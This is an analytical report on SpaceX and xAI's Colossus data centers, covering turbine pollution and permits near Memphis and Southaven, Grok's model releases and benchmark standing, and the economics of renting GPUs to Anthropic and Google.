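*SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026) reported that the company had powered down 11 turbines by the end of August. In its October brief, the company said it had shut down and removed "nearly a dozen", so it had probably made little progress in the six weeks between. About 58 turbines were left, and the company would need to retire roughly six a month to finish on time.

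The permanent plant that will replace the temporary turbines was under construction in August, according to *SpaceX оставит спорные газовые турбины ещё на год* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The ServerNews headline described the plan as replacing "illegal" turbines with exactly the same kind. That fairly describes the fuel and basic technology but overlooks the pollution controls. MZX Tech gave a nitrogen oxide concentration of 2 parts per million for some of the turbines in its application for the permanent plant, while xAI's consultant had reported 25 parts per million for the larger temporary ones.

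The permanent plant will be too small to run even Colossus 2. Epoch AI's late November estimate of 1,246 megawatts of IT power implies a peak demand of more than 1,700 megawatts, about 500 more than the plant can supply. MACROHARDRR, Minihard and the other new buildings will need power too. The company therefore has to find a lot more permitted generation or a large grid connection by July 2027, or delay some of its GPUs.

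xAI has already installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. Their permits allow 25 percent more pollutants, and the engines have raised concern about carbon monoxide. If they are among the 41 turbines in the March permit, they don't close the gap.

### How much the turbines could emit

Burning gas at high temperatures makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These can irritate the airways, and they help form smog and fine particles, which harm the lungs and heart. The turbines also emit some fine particles directly, along with carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

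The figures for the two sites describe potential emissions, the most a plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year.

| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Formaldehyde, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, up to 35 without permits | 1,000 to 2,100 | — |
| Colossus 1, 15 with a permit | 87 | 9.5 |
| Southaven, 27 without permits | more than 1,700 | 19 |

The Southaven estimate, from Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, also includes up to 180 tons of fine particles and 500 tons of carbon monoxide. The lawyers used manufacturers' specifications, standard EPA factors and emission rates that xAI's own consultant had given the regulator, so the company would find it hard to dismiss the inputs as biased guesses.

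The permitted and unpermitted turbines differ mostly in their equipment. The 15 permitted turbines use selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia and a catalyst turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. In Southaven, xAI fitted the same system to its 14 smaller turbines. The other 13 were larger and had weaker controls, mainly water injection, which cools the flame. If the smaller turbines perform like those at Colossus 1, they emit about 6 tons a year each, or about 80 of the 1,700 tons in total. Each larger turbine could then emit about 125 tons a year.

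Actual emissions were probably below the maximum, at least at first. A thermal camera flown over the site on 31 October 2025 showed at least 9 of the 18 turbines running. But the flight captured only one moment, and older turbines can pollute more than their specifications indicate. Without a permit, xAI had no duty to monitor emissions and report them to the public. Even the Tennessee permit does not require continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides.

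The NAACP's estimate has risen as the plant has grown. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the alleged total at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Like the earlier figures, these are probably potential emissions, although the headline uses the word "emits".

### What the air monitors can show

xAI says the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The Southern Environmental Law Center says four of the area's five ozone monitors recorded levels above the federal limit. Both claims can be true, because the EPA's official designation stays in place until the agency changes it. The law center asked the EPA to change it in June 2025.

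The ozone readings are weak evidence against the turbines. The law center used four years of data that it had by June 2025, and the first turbines at Colossus 1 arrived in June 2024, so at most about a year of the data could reflect them. The Southaven turbines came after the petition and can't have affected the readings. Ozone is also hard to trace to a single source. It forms over several hours as sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and other gases, often far downwind, and the area has highways, a refinery and other industry. The readings do support the argument that the area had little room for another large source of nitrogen oxides.

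xAI says monitoring data and its experts' models show that the turbines have not caused violations of the air standards and will not do so. This is a narrower claim than saying that they do no harm. A plant can raise pollution for the people closest to it without pushing a regional monitor over the limit, and fine particles can harm health below the limit. The NAACP also doesn't need to prove a violation of air standards to win its main claims, which concern the missing permits and controls.

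The health data have similar limits. Freed slaves founded Boxtown, the neighborhood beside Colossus 1, in 1863, and its residents are 99 percent Black. A 2013 study estimated that the cumulative cancer risk from toxic air in southwest Memphis was four times the national average, but the turbines can't be the cause because xAI arrived 11 years later. The American Lung Association also gives Shelby County an F for ozone, but that grade covers the whole county. Residents already breathed bad air before xAI added to it, and these figures don't measure how much the company has added or whether anyone became ill as a result.

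To isolate the turbines' effect, researchers would need hourly records of which ones were running, together with readings from monitors upwind and downwind. They might see a difference in nitrogen dioxide near the plant fairly quickly. To measure any effect on cancer or heart disease, they would have to follow many people for years and account for smoking, work and other pollution.

### The neighbors and the company

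Noise is easier to trace to the plant. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby in Southaven, told Gaffney that it keeps her children awake at night. She bought her house for $79,000 and doesn't think her family could afford to move. Gaffney compared the noise to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it.

xAI has offered to buy out some residents if they agree not to join a lawsuit against it over the noise, according to *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (Ireland, 2026). The offer could be a good deal for families who want to leave, but it reduces the number of people who can sue and does nothing for those who stay.

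The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is a mile away. State representative Justin Pearson, a Memphis Democrat, said that "the amount of tax money is not worth our lives". Residents and the NAACP object that the company put the plant there without asking them, and that it keeps choosing places where many Black people live. Stanciuc reported that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. In Southaven itself, the share is about 39 percent.

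xAI replies that it had the regulator's approval, that the turbines are temporary, and that it is moving to permanent power with permits. It called the permitted plant at Colossus 1 the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The Greater Memphis Chamber has emphasized the size of the company's investment, and Mississippi's governor told the court that "vital state and national interests" were at stake.

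xAI's strongest argument is that it is replacing the worst turbines with much cleaner ones. But the planned controls also weaken its case for the temporary plant, because xAI already knew how to reduce the pollution. It had fitted catalytic systems to its smaller turbines by November 2025. It ran the larger ones with weaker controls because it wanted the power sooner.

### Cooling water and the delayed recycling plant

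Almost all the electricity a GPU uses becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled data center, fluid circulating in a closed loop carries that heat away from the chips. The loop uses little water once it is full, but the heat still has to leave the building. Cooling towers release it by evaporating water, which operators have to replace. Air-cooled chillers use fans instead, which saves water but takes more electricity.

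Protect Our Aquifer, a Memphis environmental group, documented that xAI uses 1.3 million gallons of water a day, which is projected to rise toward 5 million. The water comes from the Memphis Sand aquifer, an underground layer of sand that supplies the city's drinking water. Evaporating 9,400 gallons removes roughly the heat that one megawatt of computers produces in a day, so evaporating all 1.3 million gallons would remove the heat from about 140 megawatts of computers, close to the power of the first cluster at Colossus 1.

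Colossus 2 may use much less water for its size, because the chillers that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted there in 2025 were air-cooled. But its water use also depends on the cooling xAI chose for the later phases, and many of the temporary turbines at its power plant use purified water to reduce nitrogen oxides.

xAI promised to stop relying on the aquifer for cooling by building an $80 million wastewater recycling plant in Memphis. It broke ground in August 2025. In a plant of this type, called a membrane bioreactor, bacteria break down the waste and ceramic filters remove the bacteria and other particles. The water doesn't have to be clean enough to drink, only clean enough not to clog or corrode the cooling equipment.

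Musk later put the project on hold until Colossus 2 was complete. Mayor Paul Young and McGowen responded with public letters urging the company to finish the plant. Money was probably not the obstacle, since SpaceX's AI segment spent $80 million on buildings and equipment about every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The completion of Colossus 2 is a poor deadline because the company has kept adding buildings to it.

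## What the computing power has done for Grok

By December 2026 SpaceX had what was probably the largest AI training site in the world, but other companies had the strongest models. In August Grok had come within two points of first place in a widely used independent ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released better models, while Grok 5, which xAI had said in January was in training, still had not come out.

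### How computing power becomes a better model

The cost of pretraining is fairly easy to estimate. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the GPUs do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 50 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Musk's figures for Grok are total parameter counts, so they aren't enough to work out how much computing the models took to train.

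More computing improves a language model's predictions, with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a standard measure of prediction error fell by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in computing. A second 11 percent drop therefore takes a hundred times the original amount.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that software can check, such as solving a math problem or writing a program that has to pass tests. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task and four pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The training software makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (the score minus the average), and the steps in the other 12 less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing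 from them. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that are hard for the model but not impossible.

A company can also use more computing power on each answer, so that the model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, try several approaches and check its work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its Intelligence Index at the model's lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. The highest setting cost ten times as much per task.

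### Reinforcement learning at "pretraining-scale"

xAI's January claim about Grok 4 concerned the balance between the first two stages. If a company had used 100 units of computing for pretraining and 5 for reinforcement learning, raising the second figure to 100 would almost double the total. xAI had the GPUs for this. It trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site.

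The claim is weaker evidence about results than it seems, because a unit of computing provides far fewer corrections in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A model gets a correction for every token it reads in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and code before getting a single score. The model can learn things from that score that it can't learn from ordinary text, such as how to recover from a mistake, but doubling the total computing doesn't double what it learns.

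The approach worked for a while. Musk called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world" at its launch in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Artificial Analysis ranked it first that month. But any company with enough GPUs could copy the approach, and by early June 2026 the only models scoring above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index came from two other companies. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the version of the index in use in August 2026.

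### The models released in 2026

The table lists the main Grok models since the Series E. The sizes come from Musk's posts, except Grok 4.6's, which is an inference. The scores are on the August 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | By 17 February | — | — |
| Grok 4.3 | April | — | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 1.5 trillion | 56 |
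| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | probably 1.5 trillion | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 2.1 trillion | — |
| Grok 4.8 | Still in testing in December | 2.5 trillion | — |

Grok 4.20 came before Grok 4.3, despite its number. Its date in the table is less certain than the others because it comes from an anonymous web article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*.

The largest improvement, 18 points, came with Grok 4.5. Its base model, V9, had three times as many parameters as the model then answering most questions on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). SpaceXAI had also trained it on data from Cursor. Because the size and the data changed together, the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

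Grok 4.6 gained another five points in five weeks, apparently without a larger base model. Musk had said in July that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters. But *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes Grok 4.7 as having a "new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6, so the bigger model was probably not ready in August.

The improvement in Grok 4.6 came from later stages of training, which *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes. First, the company gave the model a longer period of supplemental training on engineering data and on text that other models had written. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked examples produced by Grok 4.5, after other models had filtered out the bad ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks such as web development, computer-aided design and office work. Some of the training data also took computing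 power to produce, because GPUs running Grok 4.5 had generated it.

In June Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. SpaceXAI released one in each of the next three months, though Grok 4.6 probably wasn't trained from scratch. It did not release Grok 4.8 in October or November.

### What happened to Grok 5

Musk described Grok 5 at an investment conference on 14 November 2025, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. It was to have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and to handle text, images, video and sound. Musk gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means matching people at most intellectual work. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

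On 8 April, a week after that quarter ended, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. SpaceX's June prospectus still described Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2. In August, Musk said SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced in 25 years, hoping to make it the world's best AI engineer.

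On 10 November Musk said Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5 and might be two or three months away. That would mean January or February 2027, at least nine months after the end of the original quarter. 新智元 reported on 7 December that the model was still unreleased and that SpaceXAI had not announced its final size. The company rewrote its training software during the year, so the model it releases may not be the one it was training in January.

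A larger model also isn't necessarily a much better one. If 6 trillion parameters is twice the size of Grok 4's base, that base had about 3 trillion. Grok 4.5 is half that size and much better.

### Where Grok stands

SpaceXAI came closest to the lead in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) counted SpaceX among AI's elite again and quoted Musk's prediction that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". He later said it would be released around 12 September, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

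Grok 4.7 came out nine days after that and did not beat every existing model. In SpaceXAI's own comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on four of seven benchmarks. The widest gap was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long tasks done by typing commands into a computer, where Fable scored 57.9 percent and Grok 38.0. Grok led in electrical engineering and legal work, and narrowly on one of the two software tests. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that a week before the launch, Musk had rated Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Opus 5.0, by then an older Anthropic model.

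Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index on 27 October. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest scores, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Grok 4.7 therefore scored no more than 50, unless Artificial Analysis hadn't tested it yet. Six models took first place across the nine tests in the index, and none was a Grok model.

The leading models have improved since then. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its article *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

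Artificial Analysis gives Grok 4.6 a score of 31 on its index. It doesn't name the index version beside the score, but the subjects it mentions match the new version. If the score is from that version, Grok 4.6 is one point behind the best Chinese models that anyone can download and four points behind Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting.

The drop from 61 to 31 came from a change in the index, not a decline in Grok 4.6. The new index has harder questions, and most of it relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Artificial Analysis also removed GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work on which Grok 4.6 had come second. Grok's position fell partly because the test changed and partly because rivals released stronger models. Grok 4.7 would probably score above 31, since it beat Grok 4.6 on every test that SpaceXAI reported.

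Grok's advantage is its price. SpaceXAI charges $6 for a million tokens of Grok 4.7's output, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Grok 4.5 came close to the best coding agents while using far fewer tokens. For a company with thousands of routine programming jobs, the savings may matter more than a few points on an index. SpaceXAI may be accepting low profits to win customers, so the price doesn't show what the model costs to run.

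On 10 November someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Opus 5.5, and he said it couldn't. He also called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece.

### How much does computing power decide?

Anthropic, which rents some of SpaceX's GPUs, provides the best evidence that a model's abilities depend on more than computing power. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made the case for scaling, is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of how many operations the models took had typically been too high.

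By Epoch AI's late November estimate of Colossus 2's capacity, a training run at a third of the chips' maximum 8-bit speed would do about 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ in 29 hours. The site's first cluster, which was already running in January, would have needed about six days. No company would devote its whole site to one model without interruptions, but even if training took ten times as long, xAI had enough GPUs in early 2026 to match the training of most Claude models that year.

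Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because its advantage is more in methods than in data centers. Kaplan was also arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit how capable models may become. But Anthropic knows how much computing power it used, and a company trying to impress investors with its scale would be unlikely to report a low number.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need experiments as well as thought to find better algorithms. They may try a hundred ideas on small models, test the ten best on larger ones and use two of them in the final run. The operation count for the finished model probably leaves out most of this work. A company with more GPUs can test more ideas at once and find out sooner which ones fail. It also needs GPUs to generate training examples and to serve its customers.

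Anthropic's agreements to rent GPUs from SpaceX suggest that better algorithms have not made large numbers of them unnecessary. According to 新智元, the agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

A model can also use more computing power without having more parameters. 新智元 cites GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that runs its calculations through some of its layers several times. It has 750 billion parameters but reportedly performs like models with 2 or 3 trillion. Reusing layers saves memory, but each pass still takes computing power.

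Both parts of Kaplan's account fit Grok's record. Without enough GPUs, xAI could not have trained several large models at the same time or released three in three months. Once a company has enough GPUs to do that, how its researchers use them matters more than having the most.

### Why the largest site did not produce the strongest model

Part of the answer is that much of the capacity is only a few months old. Epoch's estimate for SpaceX's two sites tripled between January and late November. V9 finished its basic training in late May and reached the public as Grok 4.5 in July. Grok 4.8 has taken longer. Musk expected its training to finish in mid-September, but by 10 November it had only reached reinforcement learning, and several versions were still in testing four weeks later. The Grok that people could use in December therefore came from Colossus 2 as it was in the summer, when it was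 smaller. But rivals face the same delay, and they also had new data centers to fill.

The GPUs may not have worked together as well as planned. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with communication delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Most of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are older and slower than those at Colossus 2, so they would slow down the newer GPUs in a shared training run.

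SpaceXAI also replaced JAX, a Google toolkit it had used to train models, and SGLang, an open-source program it had used to run them. Engineers who had written software for Starlink and Starship joined the AI team, and over six to eight months they rewrote the system in C and C++, languages that give programmers closer control of the hardware. Musk said the rewrite was one reason Grok 4.8 took longer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

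The rewrite could be worth the delay. If it let training runs use half of the GPUs' maximum speed instead of a third, Colossus 2 would do 50 percent more work with the same chips, like adding about 740,000 H100 equivalents without a new building or turbine. No finished model has shown the benefit yet. Musk said in November that Grok 4.8's scores were rising but that he was not impressed with its current state.

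Data may have been a bigger problem than chips, judging by what SpaceX was willing to pay for it. Shortly after its share sale in June, SpaceX exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). That is three times the Series E and almost 12 times what the AI segment spent on research and development in 2025. That spending, $5.1 billion, was more than the segment's revenue.

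Cursor's users write programs with the help of AI models. A programmer may reject a model's first suggestion, then accept and correct its second, and later the program passes or fails its tests. Cursor's records can show these steps, while public code mostly shows the finished program. A model has to learn such steps to work on its own for hours. The records can also supply realistic tasks for reinforcement learning.

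SpaceX got more than data for its $60 billion, since Cursor has customers, engineers and its own plans for a general-purpose model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI was presenting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a chatbot. Cursor gives it a place to sell that tool. But Grok's scores rose sharply in the first model trained with Cursor's data, which supports the view that Grok had lacked good coding data. SpaceXAI's results on CursorBench are weaker evidence than the independent scores, because Cursor made that test and a benefit from Cursor would be easiest to see there.

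Staff departures are a less convincing explanation. Ross Nordeen, one of xAI's co-founders, left in March 2026, according to 卜's report on a Chinese financial news site, *马斯克继续加码！SpaceX AI在德克萨斯州布局大数据中心，规模或超孟菲斯设施*. Nordeen had overseen the building of the data centers, and construction continued quickly after he left. The company then put a SpaceX software director in charge of its computing systems. Such changes can slow a research team down, but losing a construction manager does little to explain why a model reasons less well than its rivals.

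Methods and data probably explain more of Grok's position than any shortage of GPUs. SpaceXAI's own decisions support this, since it spent much of the year rewriting its software, revising its fine-tuning examples and buying a source of data. Grok 5 will be an imperfect test of how much a far larger base model adds, because the software and data will also have changed.

### How many people use Grok

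xAI's January figure of about 600 million monthly users looks high beside the one SpaceX later gave investors. The prospectus puts monthly users of X and Grok at about 520 million at the end of 2025. About 89 million of them, or 17 percent, used Grok's features.

xAI may have counted some people twice. If it added Grok's users to X's without removing those who used both, the total could have reached about 609 million. Neither company has explained the difference.

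The 89 million figure is the better measure of Grok's audience, but it is still generous because it includes anyone who used a Grok feature once in a month while reading X. It is also far below the "billions of users" that xAI hoped to reach with the new money.

By the summer, average daily users of the standalone Grok app had dropped 28 percent since April, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in PYMNTS's July article *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The app's market share fell from 10.6 percent in May to 8.7 percent in June. These figures predate the improvement in Grok 4.5 and leave out people who use Grok inside X or pay for it as a coding tool.

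## Renting the data centers to other AI companies

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting GPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok. By the third quarter, Anthropic's payments probably made up about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. In January xAI had presented its data centers as an advantage over its rivals, and its announcement did not mention renting them out.

SpaceX had already agreed in April to provide GPUs to Cursor, in the same deal that gave it the option to buy the company. If SpaceX had decided against the purchase, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, including $8.5 billion under the computing agreement. The deal was closer to a partnership than a rental, and once SpaceX owned Cursor, it was supplying the GPUs to part of its own business.

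SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it was moving Grok's training to Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Colossus 1's mismatched chips were a drawback for training but mattered much less to Anthropic, which planned to use them mainly for inference for Claude's subscribers.

### What Anthropic agreed to pay

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May. It said it would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, but gave no price. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the first public version of its registration statement. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX made the capacity available.

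Under the June version, the agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at both Colossus sites. The May text, which Willison (2026) quotes, let either company end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but the June text allows this only after an initial three months. On 28 May Musk had described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a comparison of the two companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

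At the full rate, three years of payments would come to about $45 billion. By late September the maximum had risen to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, put it at $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivery in December, after which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost two and a half times the June rate.

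Neither company has to go through with most of this. Under the October terms, neither can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or another until March 2027. After those dates, the 90-day clause applies again.

### Google and the other customers

Google signed a deal on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading, to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with other processors, memory and related equipment. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), citing SpaceX's filing that day, reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. Google pays a reduced fee until October, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

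SpaceX had to make the GPUs available by 30 September. If it missed that date, it had a one-month grace period, after which Google could leave or accept fewer GPUs at a lower fee, according to The Dallas Express. Gerut still listed Google as a customer on 20 October, ten days before the grace period would have ended.

Either company can also end the contract by giving 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argued in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the contract therefore commits Google to much less than $30 billion. If Google gave notice on the first possible day, it would leave around 1 April 2027, having paid $5.5 billion for six months at the full fee, plus whatever it paid before October.

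| Agreement | GPUs | Full monthly fee | Term ends | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Early November 2026 |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | June 2029 | About 1 April 2027 |
| Anthropic, October terms | — | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The October fee for Anthropic includes the GPUs in the June terms.

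Google described the rental as temporary capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. Google probably has more computing power than SpaceX, so its decision to rent is good evidence that GPUs were scarce in mid-2026. The startup Reflection AI is also reported to be a customer. In its third-quarter filing, SpaceX said it had signed more cloud agreements and was preparing more capacity for outside customers.

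### The price of a GPU-hour

An average month has 730 hours, so the June terms work out as follows:

Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

Google: $920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

The customers pay this whether or not they use the GPUs. If Anthropic kept its GPUs busy 70 percent of the time, each hour of actual use would cost it about $7.50.

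Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, but it is probably getting better ones. About 230,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are at Colossus 1, and most of those are H100s and H200s. The other 95,000 or so are at Colossus 2 and are probably GB200s, because Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add GB200 capacity there in June. On those assumptions, Anthropic rents about 516,000 H100 equivalents.

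The reported terms of Google's agreement don't name a GPU model. However, 110,000 is exactly the size of each of the first two clusters at Colossus 2, one with GB200s and the other with GB300s. Either cluster would provide about 278,000 H100 equivalents. The prices then become:

Anthropic: about $3.32 per H100 equivalent per hour

Google: about $4.53 per H100 equivalent per hour

Google's premium falls from 117 percent to about 37 percent, so the newer chips could account for most of the difference.

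Reports on the Google deal mention processors and memory, but Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX also include processors, along with large-scale storage and fast networking. This overlap makes bundled equipment a weaker explanation. Google may get more of this equipment per GPU, but neither company has published a breakdown.

Google signed a month later and rented a third as many GPUs, so it may have missed a volume discount. If its chips are GB300s, they also have more memory than GB200s, but H100 equivalents are a measure that doesn't include memory. SpaceX may also have charged more because it risked losing the contract if it delivered late.

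### Does the investment pay back within months?

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculated that SpaceX could earn back its spending on AI infrastructure from the rentals in less than a month. The claim rests on an early draft of the registration statement that the data firm PitchBook had reviewed. In that draft, SpaceX gave the cost of Colossus 2's first two clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt.

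Together, those clusters have 430 megawatts, so they would have cost about $1.16 billion. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, which gives a payback time of 28 days. Morningstar added that even at twice the cost, SpaceX would need 2.2 months. That implies 1.1 months at the original cost, slightly more than Morningstar's headline figure.

The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the GPUs. Morningstar called it roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, so the benchmark must be about $11 million per megawatt. That is very close to the $12 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's cost model when servers and networking are excluded. In its June prospectus, SpaceX also used the phrase "data center construction costs" when it repeated that its costs at Colossus 2 were well below the benchmarks, but it left out the $2.7 million figure.

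SpaceX's accounts also suggest that $2.7 million per megawatt is too low to be the full cost of the data centers. At that rate, the whole gigawatt that the company had at the end of March would have cost $2.7 billion. Its AI segment had spent about $26.5 billion on lasting assets since the start of 2023. Some of that money went to unfinished buildings and equipment for X, but those can't account for most of the difference.

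Morningstar also compared Anthropic's rent, which is mostly for GPUs in Colossus 1, with the $2.7 million construction cost figure for a different set of GPUs, in Colossus 2.

A fairer estimate counts all the equipment that a customer rents. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's share under the June terms has about 550 megawatts of IT power and Google's has about 240. The table uses Epoch's full cost of $38 million per megawatt, then replaces the $12 million for everything except servers and networking with SpaceX's $2.7 million.

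| Customer | Payback at Epoch's cost | Payback with SpaceX's construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | 17 months | 13 months |
| Google | 10 months | 7 months |

These payback times leave out the costs of electricity, staff and repairs, and many of the GPUs at Colossus 1 were well over a year old when Anthropic's payments began. Even so, a payback of about a year would be very good for equipment that usually works for several years. SpaceX can plausibly claim to earn its money back within months on Google's terms, but not within one month.

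The exit clauses are a bigger problem. Anthropic's June terms committed it to about six months, in which it would have paid no more than $7.5 billion to use equipment worth $16 billion to $21 billion. Google's committed payments also fall short of the cost of its share of the equipment. SpaceX will recover its investment only if these customers stay or others replace them at similar prices.

SpaceX expects revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). If that is a yearly figure, it means $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Google's contract is within that range at about $46 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic's June contract is slightly below it at $27 billion, so the prices in the forecast are realistic for 2026. It is less certain that customers would still pay them after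 SpaceX and its competitors had built many more gigawatts. Craig Moffett of MoffettNathanson argued in October that the AI boom will eventually need businesses outside the technology industry to pay for it, according to EconoTimes. SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.

### How much SpaceX depends on Anthropic

US rules require a company to file certain contracts in full, including any on which its business is "substantially dependent". In late May regulators asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it didn't have to file them. It wrote that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It also argued that its business couldn't be substantially dependent on a contract that either company could end on 90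 days' notice.

SpaceX's results since then make it look much more dependent on one customer. Its reports don't name its largest customer, but Cape Fear Advisors found that "Customer B" provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 percent in the third. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. Customer B paid about $5 billion in the third quarter, or $1.68 billion a month. That is consistent with Bloomberg's report, since it falls between Anthropic's June rate and the rate planned for December.

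Without Customer B, the AI segment's revenue would have been about $1 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third. That is still fast growth, but it came from the purchase of Cursor and rent from other customers as well as from Grok. If Anthropic had paid nothing in the third quarter, the segment would have lost billions, because most of a data center's costs continue when a customer leaves.

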